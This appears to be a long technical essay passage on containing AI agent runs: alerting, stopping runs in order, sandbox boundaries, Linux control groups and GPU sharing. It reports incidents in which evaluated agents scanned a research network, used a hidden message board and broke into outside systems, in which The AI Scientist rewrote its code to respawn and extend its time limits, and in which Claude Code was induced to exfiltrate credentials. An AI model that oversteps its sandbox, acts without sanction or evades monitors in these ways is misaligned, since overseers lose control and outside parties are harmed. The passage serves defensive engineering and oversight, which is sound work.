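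Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its manual on running online services, judges alerts partly by *precision* (the share of alerts that concern a significant event), *recall* (the share of significant events that raise an alert), and how long detection takes. An alert can have high recall but low precision. Suppose an owner has 1,000 runs a day, of which two are runaway, and the alert catches both but also flags 1% of the healthy runs. That makes about twelve alerts a day, ten of them false, so precision is 17%. A higher threshold would remove most of the false alarms, but each runaway run would use more resources before it raised an alert. If an agent spends $5 an hour on a task expected to cost $10, an alert set at twice the expected cost goes off after 4 hours, and one set at ten times goes off after 20.

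Low precision in an alert is tolerable if the response is cheap. Pausing the 64-accelerator run for half an hour while someone investigates wastes $96 of machine time. Leaving a stuck run until Monday would cost $12,096, so the pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds 0.8%. The calculation changes if people start ignoring the alerts, which Google warns can happen when alerts keep firing after a problem is over.

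An alert also won't stop a run if the people who receive it decide to carry on. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym evaluation and found the agents' message board, which ran on the service that supplied the agents with software packages. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. High-volume agent activity continued for another week, until the package service became unavailable on 4 July. In the formula, the stopping time was more than a week, even though detection had succeeded.

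### Stopping in the right order

Stopping a run completely means closing the queue to new work, revoking credentials, suspending what is running, saving what is needed, killing the processes, removing leftover machines and scheduled jobs, and checking that the run no longer uses resources. The queue is closed first because the scheduler may otherwise treat the killed processes as failed jobs and start replacements.

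Killing a process also leaves its credentials valid, so any program with a copy can keep using them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that revocation can come too late, because a token may already have been used to create another credential or to authorise a job that won't check the token again before it runs. Responders should therefore look for credentials derived from the original. They also need a separate login, since they can't use the revoked credential to save files or delete machines.

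Suspending a process stops it from acting but preserves its memory while people decide what to keep. Reserved accelerators usually still cost money, and machines that the agent rented elsewhere keep running. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends securing the logs, recording which versions of the model and evaluation were in use, and documenting the full sequence of prompts and outputs. For a training run, the latest saved parameters should be kept too. The copies should be stored somewhere the suspended system cannot write to. When OpenAI took its package service offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

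After killing a run, responders have to find everything it created outside its own machine. This is much easier if every rented machine and scheduled job has been labelled with the run's name from the start. In the mining campaign that AWS described, the intruders had protected their machines against deletion to slow the response, so an accepted deletion request does not prove that the resource is gone.

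A run can also keep using resources after the software reports that it has ended. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the cancel, timeout and approval functions of six widely used agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. In all six, at least one kind of tool call already in progress when the run was cancelled could still take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. A call to rent a machine, for example, could go through after the run was supposedly over. Timeouts varied more. One framework reported the timeout only after the late work had finished, while another refused to set a timeout on a tool it couldn't interrupt, which at least warns the developer. The tests used small scripted programs without a model, so they show that the fault exists but not how often it occurs.

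Zhu and Wang explain that an acknowledged cancellation or the end of a process, the usual evidence that a run has stopped, is not enough, because a message may already be waiting in another company's queue. They propose that the owner first retire the run's authority, so that nothing can issue new permissions under it. Every service that can still act then gets a barrier that refuses anything authorised by the stopped run, and the owner accounts for each piece of work handed from one service to another. In their small test suite, work that had already been scheduled still took effect after cancellation alone, and after the authority was retired without a barrier. Retiring the authority and adding the barrier blocked it.

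The method has three possible results: all use under the old authority has ended, some is still live, or nobody can tell. If a service provides no information, the third result applies, however long the responders wait. An owner without such a system can apply the same rule by measuring each row of the inventory and counting a missing reading as unknown, not as zero. The owner should measure again after the next scheduled job would have run, because a reading taken at noon would miss a job set for midnight.

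### A graceful stop or an immediate one

In a graceful stop, the system gets a warning and time to save its work. Running the 64 accelerators through a ten-minute warning costs $32. If the run saves its parameters once an hour, killing it without warning loses an average of half an hour of work, worth $96. Giving the warning is therefore cheaper if the work is worth keeping. In the doubling example, a ten-minute warning after 12 hours would cost more than $7,000, and there would probably be nothing worth saving.

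Killing a program abruptly can leave a parameter file half written, or an index updated without the data it refers to. It can also leave a lock that keeps other programs waiting. Any cleanup code is skipped, so machines the program would have released at the end stay rented. Programmers can prevent the worst of this by writing each new copy of the parameters under a temporary name and replacing the old copy only once the new one is complete. They need this protection anyway, because power failures and memory limits can also stop a program without warning.

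Some damage appears only when a paused run resumes. Khan found that both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, a popular agent framework, restarted the paused step from its beginning and repeated any actions it had already carried out. An agent that had rented a machine during that step before the pause would rent a second one. Three other frameworks recorded finished work and did not repeat it.

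A graceful stop relies on the program to respond to the warning, so something outside the program must enforce a deadline. If an agent has been getting around its restrictions, the warning is also risky because it gives the agent more time to act. In that case, responders can suspend the agent immediately and save its files from outside, which preserves most of the evidence without relying on the agent.

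### The rules OpenAI set out in August 2026

After its agents broke into outside systems in July, OpenAI wrote down how quickly its staff should respond to warnings. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the rules on 18 August, and the technical report repeated them later that month. Automated monitors examine the models' internal activity, written reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes after the monitors flag something concerning. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, who may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

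The last rule reverses the decision of 27 June, when a run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. It also fits the earlier calculation, in which a pause was worth its cost even if a real problem was very unlikely. If staff meet both times, a pause comes about an hour after the monitors flag the problem. That hour would cost $192 on the 64 accelerators and about $14 in the example that doubles hourly. Neither time is a hard limit, because the 30-minute notification is a goal and the pause is an expectation. The hour also excludes the time the monitors take to flag the activity.

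OpenAI was working on mechanisms that depend less on people. One would terminate an evaluation if paged staff didn't answer quickly. Others would halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. Halting by type is useful because runs with the same setup often share the same fault. AISI's alert came from one agent, but AISI stopped all the related evaluations, and the review then found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. After the July incident, OpenAI had to do something similar by hand. It paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then cleared each workload separately before resuming it.

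OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Restart approval matters because OpenAI resumed its security evaluations on 7 July, two days after taking the package service offline, and agents had reached the internet again by 8 July.

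OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, after improving its monitoring for the kinds of behavior seen in the incident, so it is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch new kinds of problems. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it watches. It mainly targets deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. An agent that reruns a broken test all weekend does none of these and may never trigger an alert, but a six-hour deadline would stop it on Friday night.

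## Choosing how strongly to isolate the system

A six-hour deadline stops an agent only if the agent can't cancel it. The mechanism that enforces the deadline has to be behind a boundary the agent can't cross, and some boundaries are much harder to cross than others. Stronger boundaries usually require more waiting time, memory or money.

AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, an overview for programmers, points out that resource limits need separate enforcement even behind a strong boundary. The boundary determines which parts of the host the agent shares with its neighbours, and therefore which of their shared resources it can use up.

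### What each boundary leaves shared

Most of the difference lies in how the agent's programs reach the kernel. A program can't open a file, start another program or send data by itself, so it asks the kernel to do so through a *system call*. If the host's kernel handles those calls, a bug in that kernel may let the program out. Stronger boundaries put other software in between, or use a different machine. From weakest to strongest, the usual choices are:

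| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What a runaway program can still use up |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, the hardware and any files the rules allow | Memory, disk and processor time, unless separate limits apply |
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | The same; even with limits, it can slow the kernel down for its neighbours |
| Container with its own user-space kernel (gVisor) | The hardware and a smaller part of the kernel | The same as a container |
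| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware, the host's storage and the program that runs the virtual machine | Disk and network capacity, and memory if the host has promised more than it has |
| Full virtual machine | The same, plus any shared folders and devices | The same as a small virtual machine |
| Separate hardware | Nothing on the machine itself | Outside storage and network services, and the owner's money |

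The order of strength is approximate. *SideKernel* (2026) accepts that containers isolate less strongly than small virtual machines, but leaves the rank of Seatbelt, the process sandbox built into Apple's computers, as an open research question.

A process sandbox is an ordinary program on which the kernel imposes extra rules, such as which folders it may write to. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built one for coding agents that needs no administrator rights. It uses a supervising program instead of control groups to limit memory. The supervisor adds up the memory that the sandboxed program requests and ends the program if the total passes the cap, which worked in a test with a 64 MB cap. Wang and Zheng consider such limits sufficient for buggy code, but say that control groups are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory. They recommend a small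 virtual machine for hostile programs from several customers on one machine.

Programs in a container call the host's kernel directly, so a kernel bug in one container is "a bug in all of them" (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) examine seven flaws from 2022 to 2024 that let programs escape containers, and argue that giving each container its own kernel would have prevented all seven escapes. However, they work for Edera, which sells such a product.

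gVisor adds a program that acts as the container's kernel. It handles system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of requests to the host's kernel, which leaves fewer bugs within reach. Some software doesn't run in it. Anjali and Swift (2025), in *Locked In, Leaked Out*, had to leave gVisor out of their file tests and replace two of their larger workloads because of its restrictions.

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, the *guest kernel*. Amazon's Firecracker, a small virtual machine or *microVM*, gives that kernel only a few simple virtual devices, which leaves less code to attack. An agent that took over the guest kernel would still have to break out of the program that runs the virtual machine. This makes escape harder but still possible, and Moore and Zenla cite attacks on Firecracker too.

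Virtual machines also limit memory use. The owner sets a machine's memory when creating it, so a test that loads an enormous data set fills the guest's memory rather than the host's. The disk needs separate limits, because a guest that keeps forcing data onto the disk can slow down everyone else using it.

A full virtual machine emulates more hardware than a small one and can run a complete desktop system such as Windows. Emulating the extra devices takes more code, which could contain bugs. Conveniences such as shared folders and a shared clipboard also reopen paths to the host, so a full virtual machine with many of them may be easier to escape than a small one with none.

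A system running on separate hardware doesn't share a kernel or processor with other workloads. It may still share a network, storage service and cloud account with them, and a runaway agent can exhaust those even from its own machine.

### How neighbours slow each other down

Programs can still interfere with each other when each has a limit on how much of a resource it can use. The kernel keeps shared records, such as its list of free memory, and often lets only one program change a record at a time, so others have to wait. Anjali and Swift measured these delays. They gave each program its own processor core and its own part of the processor's cache, then started another competing program every ten minutes.

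In the memory test, the first program slowed down on the bare host, in an ordinary container and in gVisor as the number of competing programs rose to seven. In Firecracker, it ran at a steady speed once the virtual machine had obtained its memory from the host. When the programs created and deleted files, the first program again slowed down on the host and in the container. Its speed stayed fairly steady in Firecracker, but it started out slowest there.

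The advantage was less clear in realistic work. Anjali and Swift tried six short cloud jobs, including image processing and training a small model. All the platforms slowed down on most of the jobs, and none was best at isolating every job. With two copies of a larger program on the machine, the slowdown was under 1%. An owner running a few agents on a big server can probably ignore this effect, but can't rely on memory and processor limits alone to stop dozens of agents from slowing each other down.

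### What isolation costs

Published start-up times differ so much that the choice of source can reverse the ranking:

| Boundary | Wang and Zheng | Moore and Zenla |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Not measured |
| Docker container | 300 ms | 572 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 684 ms |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 2,422 ms |
| Kata Containers, another small virtual machine | Not listed | 1,913 ms |

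Moore and Zenla measured the time until a container was running inside the virtual machine. They explain that earlier, lower figures for Firecracker cover only the virtual machine's boot, and the 100 ms in the other column probably does too. An agent can't run a command until the container is running, so the larger figure is a better estimate of how long it waits.

Startup time matters more when the owner creates sandboxes often. If a coding agent runs 50 commands and each gets a new Firecracker virtual machine, the agent waits about two minutes in total. With a new process sandbox for each command, the total is 0.3 seconds. If one virtual machine lasts for the whole task, the agent waits 2.4 seconds, and the owner can avoid that wait by starting machines in advance.

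Programs that mostly calculate lose little speed to isolation once they are running. In Moore and Zenla's processor test, Docker, gVisor and Kata were within 1% of each other. Firecracker ran at only half their speed, which Moore and Zenla attribute to poor use of its four virtual processors. Programs that make many system calls can lose much more speed. A small web-server test took 15 ms in Docker and 220 ms in gVisor. Compiling the Linux kernel, which is closer to a coding agent's work, took at least 1.5 times as long in gVisor or Kata as in Docker.

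gVisor's overhead will hardly slow an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare setting, reports that gVisor adds 2–5 ms to opening a network connection, while the model takes 500–3,000 ms to answer.

These figures are hard to combine. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review, notes that storage, network and processor settings all change the results, and recommends comparing the systems on identical hardware. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. An owner choosing between two boundaries should therefore time the actual workload in both.

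Memory use can be the main drawback of running many virtual machines. Each one needs its own kernel, and the host may not get memory back when the guest stops using it. Suppose 100 coding agents each use 185 MB at rest and 4 GB at their peak, as in the recordings by Zheng and colleagues. If five of them peak at the same time, containers need about 38 GB in total. Virtual machines that never returned memory would hold 400 GB once every agent had peaked.

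In *Tide*, Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) reduce this overhead by having the agent's software signal the host when a command has finished and its memory is free. They replayed recordings of three coding agents, each on six tasks. Memory use over the run fell by 34–45%, and running time increased by 1–5%. The exact savings are uncertain because there was only one recording per agent and task, but the test shows that much of the memory that virtual machines hold is unnecessary.

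### Anthropic's experience with three products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how three of these boundaries worked in practice. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude, the company's model, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, which programmers use on their own computers, uses a process sandbox. Claude Cowork, a tool for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer.

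Claude Code originally asked the user before writing a file, running a command or using the network, and users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. It then added a sandbox that lets Claude write inside the project's folder and blocks the network by default. Claude no longer had to ask before each action inside the sandbox, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic doesn't say how much harm the sandbox prevented.

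Approval can fail even when users aren't tired of approving requests. In an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. Claude sent the computer's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped it, because the instructions came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. A similar problem arises with resource use, because an agent has no reason to refuse when its user unknowingly asks it to rent machines.

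Anthropic reports that the Linux kernel's system-call filter, gVisor and the software that runs its virtual machines have all been dependable, but a network proxy it wrote itself failed. An outsider reported that files in a Cowork user's folder could be sent to a destination the proxy was supposed to allow. The data got out even though the virtual machine worked as designed. Anthropic then changed the proxy to check more than the destination.

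Anthropic's explanation is that skilled attackers have tested the older tools for years, while its own additions were new. This is one company's account of its own products, and it covers only the failures the company knows about. Still, it is a good reason for owners to focus their testing on what they have built themselves, including any program that counts tokens or enforces a budget.

Cowork's virtual machine also shuts out the monitoring programs that many companies install on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack. These programs can detect the virtual machine only as a single process and can't inspect what is inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. Anyone watching for runaway resource use has the same problem, because the host can measure how busy the virtual machine is but not what it is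 doing.

Isolation also made Cowork less reliable. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The agent can now respond when the virtual machine breaks and help the user find the fault.

### Making strong isolation cheaper

An agent searching for a solution often needs to return to an earlier state, for example when it tries a repair and the tests fail. A *snapshot* of the sandbox makes this possible, but ordinary systems copy so much that the agent spends much of its time waiting. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) observed in *DeltaBox* that each step changed on average only 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. It freezes the current layer of files and puts a new writable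 layer on top, and it keeps a paused copy of the running program that it can quickly duplicate.

The team replayed recorded searches in which an agent worked on real programming problems, with about 26 snapshots and 28 returns to an earlier state per search. DeltaBox took 10.83 ms to save a snapshot and 1.86 ms to return to one. Saving caused no extra delay because it happened while the agent was waiting for the model. E2B, a widely used sandbox service built on Firecracker, took 1,072 ms to save and 425 ms to return on the team's own server. The waiting came to about 40 seconds per search with E2B, compared with about 0.05 seconds with DeltaBox.

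DeltaBox gets part of this speed by running all its branches, the different attempts at one task, in the same virtual machine with a shared guest kernel. E2B usually gives each branch its own virtual machine. DeltaBox's weaker isolation means a runaway branch can starve the others of resources, though the virtual machine still protects the host. Snapshots also use memory, and without a cap or cleanup, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots and kept growing until the guest ran out. Restoring a snapshot undoes only what happened inside the sandbox.

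Other researchers isolate parts of the agent from each other. In *IsolateGPT* (2024), Wu, Roesner and colleagues consider an assistant that uses apps from different companies, such as one for email and one for booking flights. Normally all the apps share one conversation, so a malicious app can read data meant for another. IsolateGPT gives each app its own model instance and memory, and a central program passes requests between them with the user's permission.

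The experiment compared IsolateGPT with an otherwise similar assistant without isolation, on 103 standard queries. The two gave correct final answers equally often on the queries that used apps. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of the queries, but 42 of the 103 needed no app. For queries that needed several apps, it raised the average time from 30 to 65 seconds. The model bill was 1.85 times as high, measured on a tenth of the queries, because the separate instances did more planning. IsolateGPT protects data but doesn't cap processor time or memory, and an owner who adopts it for security needs a larger token budget for the same work.

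AgentBay, a service from Alibaba Cloud, makes full virtual machines easier to use by letting a person take over when an agent gets stuck. It gives each session its own machine and destroys the machine afterwards. In *AgentBay*, Piao, Min and colleagues (2025) tested the isolation with a command that deletes everything it can reach and a web page that tries to steal credentials. Both did damage on an ordinary computer, but AgentBay contained them. Two attacks are a very small test, and neither tried to escape from the virtual machine.

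The other experiments concerned usefulness. When advertisements covered the text an agent had to read, it succeeded 27% of the time alone and 97% of the time when it could ask a person for help. On puzzles meant to block bots, help raised the success rate from 64% to 95%. The person usually needed less than half a minute, which could save an agent hours of retrying. The team also ran 14 easy web tasks and reported a higher score in AgentBay than on a physical machine, but the difference was a single task, with six successes against five. None of the tests measured the overhead of isolation. The paper's list of contributions describes the evaluation as "with hypothetical data", so its figures deserve little weight.

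### Three worked choices

The first example is a student who trains a small model for ten hours on a shared university server. The student wrote the script and has no wish to break out, so the likely problems are mistakes, such as a data loader that fills the memory. A container with its resource limits switched on can handle these. A virtual machine would add little extra safety, and the student would have to spend time setting up GPU access, which depends on the particular software and drivers. Start-up time doesn't affect the choice, since even Firecracker's 2.4 seconds would be less than 0.01% of the run. The choice would change if the script ran code from strangers, because the container shares a kernel with the other users' work.

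A company's coding agent runs code from strangers whenever it installs a package. It also works near valuable source code, and the company may run hundreds of copies, so one small virtual machine per task is a sensible default on the company's servers. *Tracekit Box* took this approach with Firecracker, which it calls the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give each job its own machine. If each agent gets 8 GB, a server with 256 GB can hold at most 32 agents without allocating more memory than it has. More would fit most of the time, because agents are usually idle, but the company would then need a plan for when many of them run their tests at once.

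On programmers' laptops, a process sandbox is more practical because it starts almost instantly and works with the tools already there. The company should add kernel-enforced memory limits where the operating system offers them. In both places, it should set up a way to send logs out of the sandbox before the agents start work, so that its security staff don't discover during an incident that they can't see what happened inside.

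A highly capable model may be good at escaping its sandbox, and capable models have already done so, so evaluators should plan for the inner boundary to fail. They can run each attempt in its own small virtual machine on hardware used for nothing else, so that a model that escapes finds no other team's work on the machine. According to Moore and Zenla, renting a whole physical server from Amazon costs more than $4 an hour, compared with under a cent for the smallest virtual machine. Ten such servers cost at least $6,720 for a week, which is affordable for a company that trains highly capable models but would make no sense for the student.

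Sharing a guest kernel between attempts, as DeltaBox does, would not be worth the savings here, because one attempt could interfere with the next. The evaluators should also send each virtual machine's logs to a separate computer while the test runs, so that they know what is happening inside it. They should measure resource use from the host, because a model that takes over the guest's kernel can falsify anything the guest reports.

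## Limiting processors, memory, accelerators and time

The host is also the safest place to enforce a limit. The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that wrote and ran its own machine-learning experiments, is an early illustration. In August 2024, Slashdot quoted Sakana's account of a run in which the system changed its code so that the script kept starting itself. According to Sakana's paper, quoted in the commentary *danger ai scientist danger*, the Python processes multiplied until a person had to step in. In another run, the system saved a copy of the model's parameters after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

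Sakana acknowledged that it had used very little sandboxing, and editing the experiment's code was The AI Scientist's job, so the system did not break out of anything. Saving far too many copies looks more like carelessness than an attempt to gain resources. Limits set outside the experiment's code would still have helped. A cap on processes would have stopped the script from multiplying, and a storage quota would have blocked most of the saved copies. The system could not have changed a time limit enforced by another program by editing the experiment.

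### What Linux control groups do

Linux, the operating system on most servers, sets many of these limits through control groups. The groups form a tree, and every process belongs to exactly one group. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's manual on the subject, explains that a new process starts in the same group as the process that created it, so a program can't get around a limit by splitting its work among many new processes. By default, though, every limit is set to "max", which means no limit.

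A processor limit specifies how much processor time the group may use in each period, normally a tenth of a second. To allow two cores, the owner grants 0.2 seconds of processor time per period. A test suite that runs on eight cores uses up this allowance in 0.025 seconds, and the kernel makes it wait for the other 0.075. The kernel also offers *weights*, which protect other groups by dividing a busy processor's time in proportion, without capping what any group uses. A group with a weight of 100 gets a quarter of the time when its only competitor has a weight of 300, but it can use the whole machine when the competitor is idle.

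The kernel applies two thresholds to a group's memory use. Above the lower one, it slows the group down and tries to free memory, for example by dropping cached copies of files. It doesn't kill any processes at this stage, and under extreme conditions the group's memory use can keep growing. If the group reaches the upper threshold and the kernel can't free enough memory, it kills a process in the group. The slowdown gives a monitoring program time to act. Without the slowdown, a program growing by 2.9 GB a second, the fastest change Zheng and colleagues recorded, would cross a 1 GB gap between the thresholds in about a third of a second.

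If the kernel kills only one process in a test suite, the others may be left waiting for it, so the owner can tell the kernel to kill the whole group together. If the agent's loop runs outside that group, it may restart the tests, and the kernel may kill them again. The memory limit still protects the host but doesn't end the loop. The kernel counts these kills, and a rising count is a good reason for an alert.

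Swap, the disk space that the kernel uses as spare memory, needs its own limit. Otherwise, a group that has reached its memory limit can continue to grow on disk. Heo also cautions that the accounting can miss some memory use and that use can briefly exceed the upper threshold, which is one reason to reserve some memory for the host.

Once a group reaches its limit on the number of processes, any attempt to start another process fails, while the existing ones keep running. The number of processes needs its own limit because a program that endlessly copies itself can use up the host's supply of process IDs before it uses much memory.

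The owner can limit disk traffic to a maximum number of bytes or operations per second, and the kernel delays anything above it. Programs usually write to memory first, and the kernel copies the data to disk later. The kernel can attribute these writes to the right group only on certain file systems, including ext4, Btrfs and XFS. On others it attributes them to the root group, so the limit may not apply to most of the sandbox's writes.

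None of these settings limits how much disk space a group fills. At 50 MB a second, a program can write more than a terabyte in six hours. With a *disk quota*, the file system adds up the space a user or folder occupies and blocks further writes at the limit. A fixed-size virtual disk has the same effect. The quota should also cover the number of files, because millions of tiny files can use up the file system's records while taking up little space.

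### A deadline that reaches every descendant

Limits on processor time and disk traffic make a program run longer, so they need a deadline too. Whatever enforces the deadline also has to kill everything the sandbox has started.

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) describes a small sandbox of this kind, built for training a model to work with files through typed commands. For each command it accepts, it promises four things about the resulting process and all its descendants, here called *P*:

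writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*

reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *S*

network(*P*) = ∅

time(*P*) ≤ *T*

*W* is the task's working folder and *S* is a fixed set of system folders. The processes can write only in *W*, can read only in *W* and *S*, and cannot use a network. *T* is the longest they may run, in wall-clock time. Su and Wen set *T* to 10 seconds and gave the agent six steps, so an attempt could spend at most a minute running commands.

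To enforce a time limit, a parent process starts each command in a new *session*, a collection of processes that the system can treat as a unit. The parent collects the output and, if time runs out, kills the entire session so that background jobs don't outlive the command that started them.

The specification sets no limit on memory, processor time or the number of processes. A filter rejects commands whose text resembles a known way of multiplying processes or deleting everything, but it can't recognise a script that does either by accident. At 2.9 GB a second, a program could take 29 GB of memory before its ten-second deadline. The sandbox restricts what a command can reach and how long it runs. Running it inside a control group would also limit the memory, processor time and processes it uses.

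A control group would also make the deadline more reliable. Background services often start their own sessions, so killing the original session may miss them, but they stay in their control group. A single instruction can make the kernel kill every process in a group and in all the groups below it, including any that start during the killing. The kernel can also suspend the whole group at once.

A task can run for hours even when each command has a time limit. In *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents can configure working software services, a command may run for 600 seconds and most tasks allow 40 tool calls, which together would permit 6 hours and 40 minutes. A separate limit ends each task after 20–35 minutes, depending on the task. Other limits cap the agent's output at 200,000 tokens and its model bill at $2–3. The record of each run also shows whether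 steps, time or budget ended it, which helps the evaluators tell a slow task from one that ran out of steps.

### Thirty sandboxes on one host

Suppose a host has 64 cores and 256 GB of memory, and its owner wants to run 30 coding agents, each in a sandbox with 2 cores and 8 GB. The owner creates one parent control group for all the agents and a child group for each sandbox, then uses disk quotas and a watchdog process to set the limits that control groups don't provide. In the table, the figures below the first two rows are invented but reasonable.

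| Resource | Each sandbox | All 30 together | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 2 cores | 60 cores | Programs wait |
| Memory | 8 GB, slowing from 7 GB, with no swap | 240 GB | The kernel kills a process, or the whole sandbox if the owner prefers |
| Processes | 1,000 | 30,000 | New processes fail to start |
| Disk writes | 50 MB a second | 1.5 GB a second | Writes wait |
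| Disk space | 20 GB | 600 GB | Writes fail |
| Time | 6 hours | 6 hours | The watchdog kills the group |

A sandbox can use at most 12 processor-hours before its deadline, and all 30 together can use 360. The host keeps 4 cores and 16 GB for its own kernel, the container system, the logs and the watchdog. If the agents could use that share too, the watchdog might act too slowly when the owner most needed it.

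The kernel enforces a group's own limits and those of every group above it, so a child group can set stricter limits than its parent's but cannot exceed them. If someone mistypes a sandbox's memory limit as 800 GB, the parent's limit still holds all the agents to a combined 240 GB. This works only if the sandbox cannot change the parent's settings. A container also should not have write access to the files that set its own limits.

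Nesting also determines whether an agent gains resources by starting more sandboxes, for example to test several repairs at once. If the agent sends its requests to the host's container service, the service may create the new sandboxes beside the agent's own, with 2 cores and 8 GB each. Ten requests then give the agent another 20 cores and 80 GB, although every sandbox stays within its limit. If the service creates them below the agent's group, all eleven sandboxes share the original 2 cores and 8 GB. The owner can also cap the number of subgroups. The agents in *FDE-Bench* have to build and run containers, so Ding and colleagues give each task a private container service and destroy it when the task ends.

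### Promising the same memory twice

Because agents are usually idle, the owner may want to run 60 sandboxes on the same host. Their memory limits then add up to 480 GB, twice what the parent group has. The kernel allows this because a limit caps a sandbox's memory use without reserving memory for it.

This arrangement can run out of memory when many agents peak together, even though their average use is low. If each agent uses 8 GB for a tenth of the time and 0.2 GB otherwise, the 60 agents need about 59 GB on average. Memory runs out only when 30 or more peak at once, which would practically never happen if the peaks were independent. But agents that start together often install their packages together, so all 60 can peak within the same minute. The kernel then has to kill a process, possibly in a sandbox that is well within its own limit. Without a cap on the parent group, the host's own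 programs would be at risk as well.

Promising the same processor time to two sandboxes does less damage at first. If all 60 sandboxes are busy, each gets one core instead of two, and a ten-minute test takes twenty. But an agent may treat a timed-out test as a failed repair and try again, which adds to the load.

*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much money this kind of sharing saves and how much it reduces accuracy. When the team ran three models on a benchmark of terminal tasks, the sandboxes' processors and memory accounted for 16%, 34% and 74% of the total cost, so the savings can matter. The share was far smaller at Amazon because Yan and colleagues compared the cost of sandboxes with that of the GPUs used for training.

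The tests ran on a 64-core machine with 128 GB of memory, where a control group (cgroup) limited the sandboxes to 56 cores and 112 GiB. The team recorded agents built on two models as they worked through three benchmarks, then replayed the recordings and executed their commands again under different rules for sharing the machine. In one benchmark, AlgoTune, agents try to make algorithms faster, and each sandbox requests 8 cores and 16 GB. Under strict reservation, only seven of these sandboxes fit at a time.

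The main measure was *fidelity*, the share of commands that took no more than 10% longer than on a machine with reserved resources. Strict reservation kept fidelity high but wasted capacity. In one science benchmark, it used an average of 23% of the processors over six hours. Work finished sooner if sandboxes started whenever the machine seemed to have room, but the processors then ran at 100% for an hour and many commands slowed down.

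TideSand, the team's system, puts a program between the agent and the model. When the model replies with a command that may need a lot of processing, the program uses the sandbox's recent commands to estimate the demand. It then holds the reply until the machine has enough free capacity, which looks to the agent like a slow model. If memory runs short, TideSand moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk and brings it back before their next command. If several commands still overload the machine, TideSand returns some sandboxes to a saved state and repeats their commands later. This was necessary for fewer than 0.5% of calls.

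With this method, the machine completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as under strict reservation, at similar fidelity. Compared with simpler ways of overcommitting the machine, fidelity was 7–44% higher at similar throughput. The team also tested its own adaptation of the method of Zheng and colleagues, which slows down competing commands, and measured fidelity between 52% and 84%. That result deserves some caution because the team was adapting a method that competes with its own.

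The most useful finding for owners is that simple overcommitment distorted scores far more than TideSand did. The team graded identical AlgoTune solutions under each rule, so any difference came from the machine and not from the agent's work. Simple overcommitment raised scores by an average of 77% (standard deviation 278%). TideSand lowered them by an average of 4% (standard deviation 14%), which was close to the difference between two runs with reserved resources. An agent that learns from distorted scores could be rewarded for running when other workloads on the machine were light.

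The experiments used one type of machine and left out GPUs. They replayed fixed recordings, so they can't show how agents would have reacted to slower commands. Li and colleagues found no ready-made way to isolate memory bandwidth, the rate at which programs move data to and from memory, so some interference remained. TideSand controls when commands run but doesn't limit their total number. A looping agent could get through more iterations on a well-shared machine than on a congested one, so it still needs a deadline. The owner has to decide whether time in the queue counts towards that deadline, because if it does, a healthy agent might run out of time while waiting for others.

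### Sharing an accelerator

The ordinary processor and memory limits don't apply to a GPU, which has its own processors and memory. A job can stay within 2 cores and 8 GB on the host while it occupies an entire accelerator. NVIDIA, the main maker of GPUs for deep learning, supports three ways of dividing one:

| Method | Computation | Memory | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Jobs take turns on the whole GPU | Nothing caps each job's share | Jobs have separate contexts but no partition of the hardware |
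| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Jobs run at the same time, with optional caps or fixed partitions | Jobs can't read each other's data, but share capacity, cache and bandwidth | A fatal fault normally stops every job on the GPU |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Each instance has its own processors | Each instance has its own memory, cache and path to memory | A fault stays within its instance |

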